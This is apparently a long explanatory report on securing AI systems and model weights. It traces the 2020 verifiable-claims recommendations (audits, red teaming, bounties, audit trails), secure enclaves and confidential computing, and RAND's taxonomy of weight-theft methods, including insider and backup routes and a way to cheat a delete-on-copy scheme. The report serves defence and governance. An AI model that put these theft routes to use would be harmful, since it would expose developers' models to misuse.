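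## What did the 2020 verifiable-claims report recommend on security?

Zabel and Muehlhauser warned in 2019 that states would try to steal AI technology, but in the 2020 report Brundage and colleagues were mainly worried about broken promises. More than 80 AI organisations had published ethics principles, and outsiders could seldom check whether they followed them. Brundage and colleagues compared this with air travel (p. 4). Passengers trust an aircraft manufacturer because of the technology, laws and institutions that keep flying safe, rather than its publicity about safety, and AI had few safeguards of that kind.

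The report's examples of typical claims by developers vary in how easily they can be checked (p. 64). Hardly any evidence could refute a developer's claim that it will act in line with society's interests. If a developer claims that it will follow its own stated rules for using data, an outsider who can see the records could catch it breaking them. For more complicated claims, the report points to a method from aviation and nuclear power (p. 65). The developer divides a claim into smaller ones, then gives evidence for each and an argument that connects the evidence to the claim.

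Several practices recommended in the 2020 report would supply evidence for a developer's security claims. To take an example that isn't in the report, a developer that claims its weights are safe from thieves might say that only 12 employees can open the file, that a log records each time they do, and that a hired team spent a month trying to copy the file and failed. An outsider could check all of this.

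The authors also wanted competing developers to be able to check on each other (p. 1). A company that can see its rivals testing carefully has less reason to skip its own tests, which Dafoe worried that races would lead companies to do.

### Ten mechanisms

| Mechanism | Who should act | What they should do |
|---|---|---|
| Third-party auditing | A coalition of stakeholders | Set up a task force on how to conduct and fund audits |
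| Red teaming | Organisations developing AI | Run exercises and share methods and tools |
| Bias and safety bounties | AI developers | Pilot them |
| Incident sharing | AI developers | Share more, including through joint channels |
| Audit trails | Standards bodies, with academia and industry | Write requirements for safety-critical uses |
| Interpretability | Developers and funders | Support research into how models work |
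| Privacy-preserving machine learning | AI developers | Develop, share and use tools, and measure them against common standards |
| Secure hardware | Industry and academia | Develop security features for AI chips |
| Measuring computing power | One or more AI laboratories | Account for a single project in detail |
| Computing power for academics | Government funders | Pay for much more of it |

The first five recommendations come from security practice or closely resemble practices used there. In 2018 most such practices were still open questions, including who should do red teaming. By 2020 every recommendation specified who should act on it.

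The purpose of red teaming had also changed. The 2018 report recommended it so that developers would find weaknesses before attackers did. The 2020 report kept that aim, but its summary presents red teaming as a way "to demonstrate AI developers' attention" to possible misuse (p. 2). Even a red team that finds no flaws may be quite useful for reassuring a customer, provided the customer has reason to think the team was competent.

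Some of the 2020 recommendations are no bolder than those from 2018. The 2018 report had already firmly recommended red teaming, and the 2020 proposal for a task force to research auditing is a cautious first step. Responsible disclosure, which the 2018 report called vital, gets only passing remarks in 2020. Formal verification of machine learning isn't among the ten mechanisms, and the 2020 report describes it as still in its infancy (p. 22).

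### Auditors and red teams

Brundage and colleagues accepted that a developer may have good reasons to withhold commercial secrets, personal data or details that would help people misuse a system, but recognised that the same reasons can tempt a company to avoid scrutiny (p. 11). An independent auditor can address this problem by examining private information and telling the public only the findings. Auditors might check how well a system protects users' privacy, how thoroughly the developer tested it for safety and security, or where the data and labour came from.

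The authors described four possible arrangements for auditing AI developers. The audits could be done by an independent body with government powers to punish developers, by several government agencies together, by private experts, or by developers themselves, who would publish some of the results. Nobody had yet established methods for auditing AI, so the authors wanted a task force to decide which kinds of system to start with and how to protect intellectual property. One way to pay for audits was a "regulatory market", in which a government sets a goal, such as a certain level of safety, and private regulators compete to find the best way of achieving it.

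The report acknowledged that someone would have to pay for audits, and expressed doubt that licensing auditors would be feasible in a field as varied as AI. It expressed hope that reputation would help keep auditors honest, as in financial accounting, where companies prefer credible auditors (p. 12). This seems optimistic, since a company with something to hide may prefer a lenient auditor.

The 2020 report defines red teaming more broadly than the 2018 examples suggested. The target can be "a plan, organization, or technical system", and the exercises should reveal an organisation's own weaknesses as well as those of its AI (p. 14). A team that attacked the whole organisation would probably try to reach its trained models. But the recommendation is only that developers should explore risks from the systems they develop.

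The report said that developers often fail to foresee how their systems will go wrong or how attackers will exploit them, and that few had staff who knew about adversarial machine learning or threat modelling (working out who might attack and how). It therefore suggested a community of red-team specialists from different organisations, perhaps devoted to one kind of AI. Its members would learn which attacks were common across the industry, and small companies could share the cost of a good team.

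Sharing lessons is harder where companies compete intensely. Makers of self-driving cars, for example, could learn a lot from each other's failures but also have secrets to protect. In such cases, the report suggested that companies share only tools and lessons that aren't proprietary (p. 15). It also warned that if every red team learned the same methods, they would all miss the same flaws and give everyone a false sense of security.

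A company's announcement that it has a red team is weak evidence for outsiders, because the company could give the team only three days and very little access. The report said that a red team should increase trust only if its methods work and the company can show that it uses them. It called auditing a "meta-mechanism" because auditors could assess the quality of the red teaming (p. 12).

### Bounties, incidents and logs

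People outside a company had little incentive to look for bias or safety problems in its AI, and no formal way to report them. Some had gone to the press or social media instead. The report recommended that developers pilot bounties for finding such problems, and cited racial bias in a widely used health algorithm as an example of one that takes serious work to find (p. 16).

Bounties originated in computer security, but the report recommends them for bias and safety, and says only that bounties for security flaws "could also be explored". The authors may have thought that ordinary bug bounties already covered security, although those wouldn't necessarily pay for an attack that extracts a model through its normal interface.

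A company that starts a bounty programme has to decide how much to pay for flaws of different severity, who judges the submissions and when to make them public. The report gave a sensible answer to a question left open in 2018, which was what to do about a flaw that nobody can repair. The company might pay for it anyway, because users benefit from knowing where the system fails (p. 17). For example, a carmaker whose classifier misreads a stop sign with a certain sticker on it could reward the finder and warn its customers. However, there may be too few skilled people to search thoroughly, and a badly designed programme could draw them into pointless work.

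Incident sharing means publishing cases in which an AI system's unexpected or unwanted behaviour caused harm or could have done. Companies rarely do this because publishing a report can damage their own reputation while mainly helping other developers avoid trouble. A company therefore has little incentive to publish, even when the report would help the industry more than it would hurt the company.

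To lower that cost, Brundage and colleagues proposed that a neutral organisation collect reports under non-disclosure agreements and remove the companies' names (p. 19). The Partnership on AI, a non-profit coalition of companies and civil-society groups, had already started a public model, the AI Incident Database, by having volunteers and contractors gather publicly known cases. The authors cautioned that sharing incidents doesn't ensure anyone fixes the cause, and that outsiders would need other evidence to know whether a company had reported everything.

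The report's definition of an incident is about how an AI system behaves, so the theft of a model would probably not count, since a stolen copy may behave exactly as its maker intended. The authors hoped that shared red teams would exchange information about "security-related AI incidents" (p. 15), but didn't say whether these included thefts.

An audit trail gives incident investigators the records they need. It logs the steps in a system's operation, and possibly its design and testing, much like an aircraft's flight recorder. AI systems lacked such logs, so it was hard to hold anyone accountable for the systems. The report recommended that standards bodies write audit trail requirements for safety-critical uses of AI and publish them free of charge. Log designers would have to balance efficiency against completeness and protection from tampering (p. 24).

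One common way to reveal tampering is to give each entry a fingerprint that depends on the previous one:

hᵢ = H(hᵢ₋₁, entryᵢ)

H is a function whose result changes completely if anyone alters a single character in its input. If the developer secretly rewrites entry 40, the fingerprints of that entry and every later one will change, and an auditor who kept a copy of the latest fingerprint will notice.

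A log like this could also record who opens the weight file. The report's examples of what to log were code changes, records of training runs and a model's outputs (p. 25). Those records might let an investigator spot a customer extracting the model through queries, but not an intruder copying the file.

### Three mentions of theft

The main text and appendices have little of the vocabulary of theft.

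| Word | Uses | Subject and page |
|---|---|---|
| theft | 3 | models (twice on p. 29); data and models (p. 33) |
| steal, exfiltration, espionage, confidentiality | 0 | |
| weights | 1 | a software bug that could load the wrong weights (Appendix VI) |
| intellectual property | 4 | audits (twice on p. 12); shared red teams (p. 15); access to models (p. 28) |

The 2020 report's three mentions of theft all concern models, and they are clearer than most of the 2018 report's material on theft. Two introduce secure hardware as a defence. The third is in the section on privacy-preserving machine learning, a set of methods for training and using models without exposing the data or, sometimes, the model.

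That section begins with three risks (p. 28). Someone may access the training data, infer private information from the trained model, or access the model itself when this is unacceptable, for instance because the model reflects one person's preferences or is someone's intellectual property. The first two risks are about privacy. The third is close to weight theft, but neither example is a model that would be dangerous if stolen.

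Two of the methods the report describes protect only data. In federated learning, many phones train a shared model, and each sends back changes to the model instead of its owner's messages or photos. This does not keep the model secret, since every phone usually receives a copy to train.

The other method, differential privacy, adds random noise so that nobody can learn much about an individual. The authors illustrated it with a survey in which people flip a coin before they answer. Those who get heads tell the truth, and the rest flip again and let the second coin answer for them. If a share p of people would truthfully say yes, the expected share of yes answers is

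p/2 + 1/4.

A researcher who counts 40% yes answers can work out that p is about 30%, but can't tell whether any particular person's yes was honest. Brundage and colleagues wrote that these techniques don't "protect the model itself from theft" (p. 29). They cited a survey of attacks on networks that run on "edge" devices, such as phones, rather than on a developer's servers.

The report says that encrypted computation addresses the risk, because a model can train and run while it and the data stay encrypted. But the benefit it names in the next sentence is protection for the data, which the people training the model can't see or leak. Protection for the model comes up only briefly, in a remark about sharing sensitive models with auditors and in an example from OpenMined, an open-source project. OpenMined planned a service that would let a model owner and a data owner make a prediction together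 without revealing the model or the data to each other.

Encrypted computation can protect a model's weights. For example, a very small model might multiply its input by a single weight, w = 6. The owner splits the weight into two random-looking parts, 41 and −35, and gives one to each of two servers. For the input 2, the first server calculates 82 and the second −70. These add up to 12, the correct output, though neither server ever held the number 6. Real systems use arithmetic that wraps round, like the hours on a clock, so that one part alone reveals nothing about the weight.

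A thief would have to break into both servers to steal the weights. The method slows the network down, because some steps, such as replacing negative numbers with zero, can't be done by the servers separately, and they must exchange messages each time. The report acknowledged the extra computation and communication, but it didn't mention that the owner may still have an ordinary copy of the weights, which the method doesn't protect.

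In the 2020 report, "security" sometimes means guarding the model, but only in the parts on privacy methods and hardware. In the passages on auditing, red teaming and bounties, it usually means that a system is secure for the people who use it or are affected by it. Model extraction, which the 2018 report listed as a threat, appears in the 2020 report only in the title of a cited paper, where it means a technique for explaining a model's behaviour.

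The appendix on arms control comes close to explaining why theft matters. It contrasts computer chips, which inspectors can count and track, with insights, data, code and models, which people can copy and distribute at almost no cost (p. 69). The authors concluded that governments might do better to control hardware. They could equally have concluded that a developer should guard a dangerous model very carefully, since anyone who stole one copy could make many more.

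### How can an auditor see secrets without spreading them?

Anyone who can examine a developer's secrets can also leak them or have them stolen. The risk depends on what an auditor is checking. An auditor can test a recruitment system for bias by sending it made-up applications, without access to the weights, but will need internal records to find out what data the developer used.

An auditor checking the defences against theft wouldn't need to see the weights, but would want a plan of the network, a list of the people with access, and the results of earlier attempts to break in. This information would also be very useful to a thief. Open Philanthropy had been cautious about hiring a security expert for a similar reason.

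The 2020 verifiable-claims report said that any form of oversight would probably face difficulties over proprietary data (p. 13), but it mostly left the problem to others. It said auditors should get "privileged and secured access" (p. 11), without explaining how to secure it, and assigned the question of intellectual property to the proposed task force.

The report's other proposals contain more practical ideas. The neutral organisation that collects incident reports would see the companies' names and remove them before anyone else read the reports. An auditor might see how much computing power a company uses, which the company may not want to publish (p. 36). Such intermediaries reduce the number of people who learn a secret, but each is another place it could be stolen from. Encrypted computation could help by letting a developer share a sensitive model for auditing without exposing it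 (p. 29).

Competition law is another obstacle. Rivals that exchange unpublished business or research plans may break it, and American courts have consistently rejected safety as a defence for anticompetitive behaviour (p. 70). The report says companies could still cooperate if they set clear rules about what to share. An independent auditor would probably make that easier, because rivals would not need to see each other's information.

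Six years later, *Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) gave more detailed answers. Brundage and six of his co-authors had also worked on the 2020 report. The paper proposed that part of the audit team could read the most sensitive material at the company's offices under a strict non-disclosure agreement. An AI system might analyse information too sensitive even for that and give the auditors a summary. The company's board would receive the full report, and the public would receive a redacted one. The paper pointed out that companies already show sensitive information to accountants, potential buyers and the testers they hire to break into their networks.

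### Uptake by 2026

Red teaming and outside testing have probably done more to find flaws than to provide the evidence the 2020 report called for. British and American government institutes have tested models before release and found safety problems that the developers then dealt with. But when developers publish documents about a new model's behaviour and risks, they often leave out how the outside testers worked, and sometimes don't name them. According to Brundage and colleagues in 2026, neither companies nor testers usually publish a detailed account of the threats they considered. This makes it hard for readers to judge how well a model was tested.

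Bounties have moved beyond the pilot stage at some leading developers. OpenAI and Anthropic have both launched programmes that can cover ways around a model's safeguards. Researchers now use the AI Incident Database. In 2026, Brundage and colleagues used its latest 300 entries to test whether their list of risks was complete. The list covered every incident except those outside their subject, such as ones involving self-driving cars, and those without serious harm, such as invented citations in a book on machine learning. This is evidence that the list covers reported incidents, but weaker evidence that it covers thefts, which victims may hide or never notice.

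On paper, auditing has advanced the most. Brundage, who had left OpenAI, co-founded a non-profit called the AI Verification and Evaluation Research Institute (AVERI). He explained in *The Launch of AVERI* that it aims to make outside audits of the most advanced developers effective and universal. AVERI had raised $7.5 million by its launch and wanted $13 million to pay for 14 staff, according to The Decoder's *Former OpenAI policy chief launches institute for independent AI safety audits*. Some of the money came from employees of leading AI companies.

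AVERI's ideas are more specific than those of 2020. *Frontier AI Auditing* proposes that private organisations carry out the audits under the supervision of a government-backed body. It also calls for auditors to be accredited, which is close to the licensing that seemed doubtful in 2020. The authors put less faith in reputation too, and cite the accounting scandals at Enron and Wirecard as a warning about auditors who get most of their income from a few large clients. AI auditors could easily end up in the same position because there are so few leading developers.

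In 2026, Brundage and colleagues explicitly included protection against theft in what auditors should examine. They listed four kinds of risk: deliberate misuse, unintended behaviour by AI systems, social harms such as emotional dependence on chatbots, and failures of information security, including the theft of model weights, research and customer data by outsiders or employees. Information security was the only one they judged fully covered in company policies, in state legislation in California and New York, and in the European Union's code of practice.

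The companies' own promises are fairly specific. *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies*, by METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models, compares leading developers' policies for handling dangerous capabilities. In August 2024, METR found that every developer it studied had committed to protecting its model weights from theft, and to defending more dangerous models against more sophisticated thieves. The 2020 report wanted outsiders to be able to check promises like these.

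Such checks were still rare at the end of 2025. Most outside evaluators had only the access of an ordinary customer, which reveals nothing about how a company stores its weights. Evaluators also focused on what models can do and paid much less attention to how companies manage risk. In 2026, Brundage and colleagues wrote that auditing in the full sense they meant did not yet exist.

The report proposed four levels of assurance. At the first, which matches the best current practice, auditors rely heavily on what the company tells them and can draw conclusions mainly about a particular system. At the second, they see more private information and examine the company as a whole. The top two levels would need technology and organisations that don't exist yet. At the highest, an auditor could rule out any serious deception by the company.

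The authors recommended the first level for advanced AI generally and the second as a near-term goal for the leading companies. A serious audit of weight security would probably have to be at the second level or above, because the safety of weights depends on a company's staff, buildings and networks. None of the completed reviews they singled out as promising was mainly about protecting weights. METR reviewed Anthropic's assessment of the risk of sabotage by its models, OpenAI and Anthropic tested each other's systems for safety, and outside experts reviewed OpenAI's safety work on gpt-oss, a model whose weights anyone can download.

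## Could secure hardware have protected a trained model?

Secure hardware is the only proposal in the 2018 report that directly addresses copying. Brundage and colleagues asked whether AI chips could include features that prevent copying, restrict access or help auditors see what a chip has been doing (p. 54). Appendix B develops the idea (pp. 85–86).

The main example of such hardware is a chip that wouldn't let anyone copy a trained model off it without first deleting the original. Like a painting, the model could change hands, but two people couldn't have it at once.

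The stated purpose was to control how many copies of an AI system exist. The paper suggests this might be desirable if the system's capabilities would be harmful in the wrong hands, or if its spread would have bad economic, social or political effects. The chip would stop a thief from copying the system, but it would equally stop the owner from making a thousand copies to sell, so the proposal has as much in common with arms control as with computer security.

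The 2018 report also considered tamper-proof chips, which already existed for cryptography. These show whether anyone has interfered with them, and their layout is so obscure that a thief who opens one can't easily work out how to defeat it. The authors suggested three uses for them in AI:

- Outsiders couldn't learn how a system works from a chip's emissions.
- A thief who carried off the machine itself would gain little, "so that stolen hardware cannot be used to duplicate an AI".
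- An organisation could commit itself to safe behaviour by building rules into a chip that breaks if anyone tampers with it.

They had several doubts. Secure processors cost significantly more than ordinary ones, and as far as they knew, nobody had developed any specifically for AI. A manufacturer might undermine the security of its own chips, or someone who controlled part of the supply chain might plant a flaw. It was also unclear who could enforce hardware rules on vendors across many countries. But AI increasingly ran on specialised chips, and they thought it might be much easier to develop and distribute secure versions of these than of general-purpose hardware.

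### The 2020 version

The 2020 report recommends that industry and academia develop security features for AI accelerators, which are chips specialised for AI calculations. Failing that, it recommends that they establish best practices for using secure hardware in machine learning, including products already on the market.

Brundage and colleagues began the section by writing that hardware security features can give strong assurances against "theft of data and models" (p. 33), but most of their examples are about privacy or verification. One is the iPhone, which keeps the data it uses to recognise its owner's face in a separate, protected part of the device. Another is a cloud customer who might want proof that the provider isn't misusing private data or running a less powerful model than it advertised. They also suggested that the most important use of security features on accelerators might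 be to prevent unauthorised access to user data.

The 2020 paper brings up copying in one sentence, which calls a guarantee that a model will never leave a particular chip "particularly promising". This is stricter than the 2018 idea, which would have let the model move. But the paper presents the guarantee as a building block for privacy and security policies and doesn't mention limiting the number of copies. By 2020, secure hardware was proposed mostly for privacy and verification, although preventing theft was still one of the reasons.

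The 2020 report is also less optimistic about specialised chips. Protected areas were by then fairly common on ordinary processors, but the maker of a specialised chip might have to redesign the protection for each new chip design. To use invented figures, if that costs $50 million, it adds $10 to the price of each chip in a run of five million, but $5,000 in a run of 10,000. According to the report, small makers of AI chips would therefore probably have more trouble than Intel or NVIDIA.

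Protection also slowed training. In one cited experiment, researchers trained an image classifier on an ordinary processor with and without protection. With protection, each pass through the data took 12.9 minutes instead of 12.3, and the finished classifier was right 90.8% of the time instead of 92.4%. These differences are small, but neither run used the specialised chips that the largest models needed.

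### One weight file in a secure enclave

The protected area is called a secure enclave or trusted execution environment. Ordinary encryption protects a file stored on a disk or crossing a network, but a computer has to decrypt the file to use it, and then anyone who controls the operating system can read it from memory. An enclave hides its part of the memory even from the operating system. Encrypted computation would also hide the weights, but Pattern Labs and Anthropic's *Confidential Inference Systems* (2025) judged it not yet mature enough to run AI models at the necessary scale and speed.

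A paper by Anthropic and the security company Pattern Labs describes how an enclave can guard a model's weights. For example, a company could use an enclave to guard the weights of the 100-megabyte image classifier from the start of this report while running it on a cloud provider's server.

1. **Encrypted storage.** The company encrypts w with a secret key k and uploads only the scrambled result, c. It keeps k in a key service, a guarded system that hands out keys under strict rules.
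2. **Launch.** The server starts a program inside the enclave. The program contains no secrets, since its only job is to load a model and run it.
3. **Remote attestation.** The hardware calculates a fingerprint of the program, m = H(program), where H is the kind of function that makes a log tamper-evident. The enclave also creates a pair of keys. Anyone can use the public key to lock a message, but only the private key, which stays in the enclave, can unlock it. The hardware signs a document containing m and the public key.
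4. **Key release.** The key service checks the signature and compares m with the fingerprint of the program that the company approved. If they match, it locks k with the enclave's public key and sends it. The provider's software carries this message but can't read it.
5. **Decryption inside.** The enclave unlocks k, turns c back into w and runs the classifier. If a separate accelerator does the calculations, it needs an enclave too, and the processor can encrypt the weights again for the short trip between them.

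If someone alters one character of the program, m changes and the key service withholds the key. NVIDIA's *Trust & Threat Model* lists what this kind of system does and doesn't protect against in the company's products. The table combines that list with the risks Pattern Labs and Anthropic described, and adds the risk of a customer distilling the model.

| Thief | Stopped? | Why |
|---|---|---|
| Someone who copies the server's disk | Yes, for now | He gets c without k, though he can keep c in case he obtains the key later |
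| A cloud operator who reads the server's memory | Yes | The hardware encrypts the enclave's memory |
| A cloud operator who substitutes a program that leaks the weights | Yes | The fingerprint is wrong |
| An insider who can change the approved program | No | The key service trusts whatever program the company has approved |
| An insider who can edit the rules for releasing the key | No | He can approve himself |
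| Someone who finds an unencrypted backup | No | He never has to deal with the enclave |
| A customer who trains a model on the answers | No | The enclave is working as intended |
| Someone who attacks the chip physically | Not reliably | NVIDIA excludes this from its protection |

The second row depends on where the company keeps k. The most convenient place is the cloud provider's key service, but then the provider technically could bypass the rules and decrypt the weights. A hacker who took over the company's administrator account could also decrypt them with a simple edit to the rules. The company can instead run the key service on its own machine or inside an enclave, but both are hard to engineer well.

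### Insiders and old copies

An enclave reduces the number of people the company has to trust. Instead of everyone who administers the server, the company mainly has to trust those who can change the program, the rules for the key, or the machines that build the program. The program is also easier to monitor than a whole data centre, because it can be small and the same version can run many different models.

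To make insider attacks harder, Pattern Labs and Anthropic suggested that the company and the cloud provider both read the program's source code, build the program separately and compare the results. The comparison would expose a build machine that had added instructions to the program. They also suggested that the company log every use of the key and, for a particularly risky model, keep the key service offline except when the enclave needs it.

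It also has to withdraw approval from old versions of the program. Otherwise, a thief can load a retired version with a known flaw, receive the key because its fingerprint is still on the approved list, and use the flaw to get the weights out.

The unencrypted backup is a more basic problem. Unless the company trains the classifier inside an enclave, w exists in readable form before the first step. Pattern Labs and Anthropic recommended destroying unencrypted copies after encryption when the weights need the strongest protection. This is risky, because a company that destroys them and later loses k also loses its model.

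### What exists in 2026

A developer could not have used secure hardware to protect a large model when the 2018 report came out. Early enclaves had little memory and needed purpose-built software, according to MIRI's *On TEEs for Privacy-Preserving Monitoring in AI Governance*. The 6 gigabytes of weights that OpenAI was withholding in 2019 would have been very hard to fit in an enclave, and the accelerators that ran such models had no enclaves, so OpenAI had to rely on ordinary security.

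Cloud providers later began to offer confidential virtual machines, which put a whole simulated computer inside the protected area and can run ordinary software. According to elsiejang1's *Confidential Computing for AI Workloads*, protection reached NVIDIA's AI chips in 2023. The Decoder's *OpenAI prepares its AI safety infrastructure for advanced AI* reported that in May 2024 OpenAI called for accelerators that can prove their identity and keep weights encrypted until loading them. The 2020 report, whose authors included several OpenAI staff, had already recommended much of this.

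The industry calls this kind of protection confidential computing. NVIDIA now supports it on its Hopper, Blackwell and Rubin generations of AI chips. *Benchmarking Confidential Computing Performance on NVIDIA Blackwell GPUs* (2026) explains that on Blackwell, the processor and the accelerators each produce evidence of their state and the links between them are encrypted, which protects the weights the whole time they are in use.

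The links between chips matter because the largest models don't fit on one chip. The 2020 report mentioned in a footnote that developers sometimes had to split a model over several machines, which makes it impossible to guarantee that the model never leaves a particular chip. NVIDIA addressed this by enlarging the protected area. Its Vera Rubin NVL72 system, announced in January 2026, protects 72 accelerators and 36 processors, and VentureBeat described it as the first to extend the protection across a whole rack.

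The overhead of secure hardware is mostly no longer a concern, at least for running models. *Crypto x AI, AI x Crypto* (2026), a survey, reports a slowdown of under 7% for a language model with 8 billion parameters and close to zero for one with 70 billion. NVIDIA's *Confidential AI Solutions* advertises up to 98% of normal performance. The 2020 report was right that scale would help, since NVIDIA sells enough chips to spread the cost of designing the protection.

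Many of the best-known uses aim to protect customers' privacy. Apple is extending its Private Cloud Compute service, which handles requests too demanding for a phone, to NVIDIA chips in Google's cloud, and NVIDIA stresses that nobody will be able to read users' conversations. The Canadian developer Cohere says in its *Security Model* that nobody involved in running its encrypted service should be able to see a customer's prompts or the answers. According to *Cohere's Model Vault now encrypts AI inference* (Kerner, 2026), the company also plans to publish the software that runs the service so that independent auditors can check it for leaks. This is close to what the 2020 report meant by a verifiable claim.

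Other uses do protect weights. Dell and SpaceXAI use NVIDIA's system to run proprietary models on customers' own premises, where the customer would otherwise have access to the weight file. According to Sina's *英伟达扩展机密计算服务，新增裸金属部署选项保护AI模型与数据* (2026), NVIDIA launched a version in October 2026 that lets developers of the most advanced models rent whole servers from other companies and manage all the software themselves. Google Cloud, Microsoft Azure and CoreWeave are among the providers that support NVIDIA's confidential computing.

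A service built to keep users' messages private can also protect the model's weights. *Private AI clouds are the future of inference* points out that if the weights are readable only inside the same enclave as the messages, a thief has to defeat the same protections to get either. But a developer gets this benefit only if it also keeps the weights encrypted everywhere else.

It is harder to tell how far the leading developers protect their own main models this way. The paper by Pattern Labs (now Irregular) and Anthropic describes a design, and Irregular presented it as research, so it isn't evidence that Anthropic runs Claude in enclaves. *AI Security Priorities*, a research agenda published in July 2026, still lists confidential computing among the measures that AI companies and governments need to implement. A company that runs the same model on several kinds of chip has to protect all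 of them, because a thief will target the least secure one.

The 2018 doubt about manufacturers still applies. A key service accepts an NVIDIA chip's signed report about itself because NVIDIA vouches for the chip, so *Trusted AI Agents in the Cloud* (2025) describes trust in the system as rooted in the hardware vendor. Someone who stole the secrets behind those signatures could pass off an unprotected machine as a secure one. By 2020, researchers had already broken the security assumptions of some enclaves. In 2025, Pattern Labs and Anthropic listed weaknesses including flaws in chips and their basic software, information leaks through side effects such as timing, and physical attacks. Outsiders have also started to examine NVIDIA's design, for example in *Blueprint, Bootstrap, and Bridge* (2025).

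### Why deletion is harder than encryption

Much of the 2018 wish list now exists in some form. Key services restrict access, attestation and logs help auditors, and a thief who steals a server that is switched off gets only encrypted weights from its disk. Companies can't yet bind themselves as firmly as envisioned in 2018, because attestation proves which program is running but doesn't stop the company from approving a different one later. None of the systems described above deletes the original when someone makes a copy.

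Encryption makes stray copies harmless, however many there are. Delete-on-copy requires proof that a copy no longer exists, which is much harder to get because copying a file leaves no mark on it. An enclave can prove what program it is running, but not that nobody made a backup earlier.

Engineers could try applying the rule to the key instead of the file. Suppose chip A holds the key k, and the owner wants to move the model to chip B. Chip A encrypts k so that only B can decrypt it, saves the encrypted message on an ordinary disk, and erases its own copy of k. If the message gets lost, the owner can send it again from the disk, so a power cut during the transfer doesn't destroy the model.

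But a cheat could get around this by letting B open the message, moving the model on to chip C in the same way, and then giving B the old message again. B and C would then both have the model. To prevent this, B needs a permanent record of the messages it has opened, in memory that nobody can reset. Chip A needs similar protection, or the cheat could restore it to its state before it erased k.

Even a perfect version of this would work only if k and the readable weights had never existed outside such chips. The developer would have to train the model inside them and keep no usable backup, so the model would be lost if the chip holding k broke. A developer with many customers also needs many working copies at once, so the chips would have to limit the number of copies instead of banning them.

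The larger obstacle is probably that few chip buyers would want a limit on copies. Model owners will pay for encryption because it keeps other people out without restricting the owner. A limit on copies would restrict the owner too, so someone else, most likely a government, would have to insist on it. The requirement would have to cover every maker of suitable chips, because a developer could otherwise train an equivalent model on chips without the limit. That would mean enforcing rules on vendors in many countries, a problem Brundage and colleagues listed among their open questions in 2018.

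A developer that only wants to count its own copies can use a simpler method, in which its key service records each enclave that receives the key and refuses further requests after a chosen number. This limits the number of authorised copies, but it can't detect a copy made from an unencrypted file.

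## Why did theft of trained models get so little attention?

Secure chips are one of dozens of measures in *Securing AI Model Weights*, which the research organisation RAND (2024) published six years after the Malicious Use report. RAND's researchers interviewed 32 experts, including government security specialists and senior security staff at leading AI companies. They listed 38 ways to steal weights, grouped into nine categories. They then estimated which attackers could use each one and worked out what a developer would have to do to stop them. Their list can be used to measure how much the earlier reports left out.

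| RAND's category | Methods | Example | Coverage in the three early reports |
|---|---|---|---|
| Running unauthorised code | 4 | Exploiting a flaw in the developer's software | General advice to follow good security practice |
| Compromising credentials | 4 | Tricking an employee into revealing a password | A story about a robot administrator's stolen password |
| Undermining access controls | 4 | Using a backdoor in the login system | Nothing specific |
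| Bypassing the main defences | 3 | Finding a less secure copy of the weights | Nothing specific |
| AI-specific attacks | 5 | Model extraction | Several short passages |
| Unusual access to data or networks | 3 | Reading signals that leak from a chip | Tamper-proof chips |
| Physical access | 7 | Breaking into a data centre | Chips that make stolen hardware useless for copying |
| Supply chain | 3 | Tampering with equipment before delivery | Flaws that someone might plant in secure chips |
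| Human intelligence | 5 | Bribing an employee | Employees who misuse an AI service |

The early reports covered some exotic routes to theft better than ordinary ones. Brundage and colleagues discussed leaking signals, stolen machines and tampered parts in 2018 because they were interested in secure hardware. None of the three reports explained how to stop an intruder from reaching the weights with an employee's password, or from finding a forgotten copy on a badly protected machine. Such attacks take little equipment. RAND mentioned a $180 USB cable that gives an attacker full remote control of a computer.

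### Five levels of security

RAND divided attackers into five tiers by skill and resources, and defined a security level for each tier. Each level includes everything in the levels below it.

| Level | Whom it should usually stop | Some of the measures it adds |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Amateurs | Multifactor authentication, access logs, basic encryption |
| 2 | Professional hackers making a moderate or untargeted effort | Weights only on servers, a key management system, monitoring of copies, outside security reviews |
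| 3 | Criminal syndicates, industrial spies and disloyal employees | Fewer people with access, software that makes copying difficult, approval by several people, two independent layers of defence |
| 4 | Most standard operations by leading state hackers | Isolated storage, hardware limits on how fast data can leave, confidential computing, four layers |
| 5 | Most top-priority operations by the most capable states | A completely isolated network, protection equivalent to that for top secret information, eight layers |

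The early reports had no such tiers for thieves. In 2018 Brundage and colleagues distinguished only between well-resourced actors, who could use espionage, and less capable ones. OpenAI's 2019 report on GPT-2 did have three tiers, but it used them to predict who would misuse the model. Useful security advice is hard to give without tiers, because defences that stop an amateur won't stop an intelligence service. RAND found that eight of its 38 methods were probably feasible only for the top two tiers, so a developer that isn't defending against states can spend its money on defences against the other 30.

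The reports also lacked insider controls. The experts RAND consulted generally agreed that insiders were a significant source of risk. At level 3, RAND recommends a programme to detect disloyal employees and red teams to test how much damage such an employee could do. Level 4 adds occasional tests of employees' integrity and vetting of investors.

RAND's limits on copying are more practical than the 2018 idea of a chip that deletes the original. Few people who work with a model need to read the whole weight file, so a developer can keep every copy on a small number of monitored servers and let staff use the model through software that doesn't give them access to the file. Some of RAND's experts insisted on cutting the number of people with direct access to the low tens, while others thought this unnecessary or unjustified.

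Leading developers are still some way from the top of the scale. Security reviews placed OpenAI and Anthropic at or just below level 3, according to Faisal (2026), in *OpenAI and Anthropic 'Highly Vulnerable' to Nation-State Hackers, Security Reviews Warn*, which reports on a *Financial Times* story from December 2026. Mehta (2026), in *OpenAI, Anthropic Cybersecurity Gaps Raise Concerns Over China-Backed Hackers*, covers the same story but puts both companies below level 3. The difference matters because level 3 is the first at which a developer can expect to stop theft by organised criminals and its own employees. Under either rating, the companies are not ready for skilled government hackers.

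AI companies know that trained models could be stolen. OpenAI has reportedly hired from the CIA (Constantin, 2026, *AI labs hire from US intelligence to fight state espionage*). But ailabwatch, a site that scrutinises AI companies' safety plans, doubted that Anthropic or its competitors were on track to protect model weights from states by 2027.

### What the authors have said

Seven explanations for the early neglect seem worth testing. The table gives what each one predicts and what kind of evidence bears on it.

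| Explanation | What it predicts | Main evidence |
|---|---|---|
| Scope rules excluded theft | The authors set theft aside, and documents with a wider scope discuss it | Text |
| Openness left little to steal | Theft comes up mainly where the authors discuss unpublished work | Text |
| Replication was cheap | The authors worry more about rebuilding than about copying | Text and some testimony |
| Security was each company's own business | The authors mention it in general terms and leave the details to companies | Inference, helped by industry surveys |
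| States seemed unstoppable | The authors treat theft as inevitable and propose no defence | Inference from one passage |
| Authors feared secrecy or an arms race | They hedge when they discuss withholding things | Text for the fear, inference for its effect |
| Authors lacked security expertise | Few security specialists took part | Lists of authors and participants |

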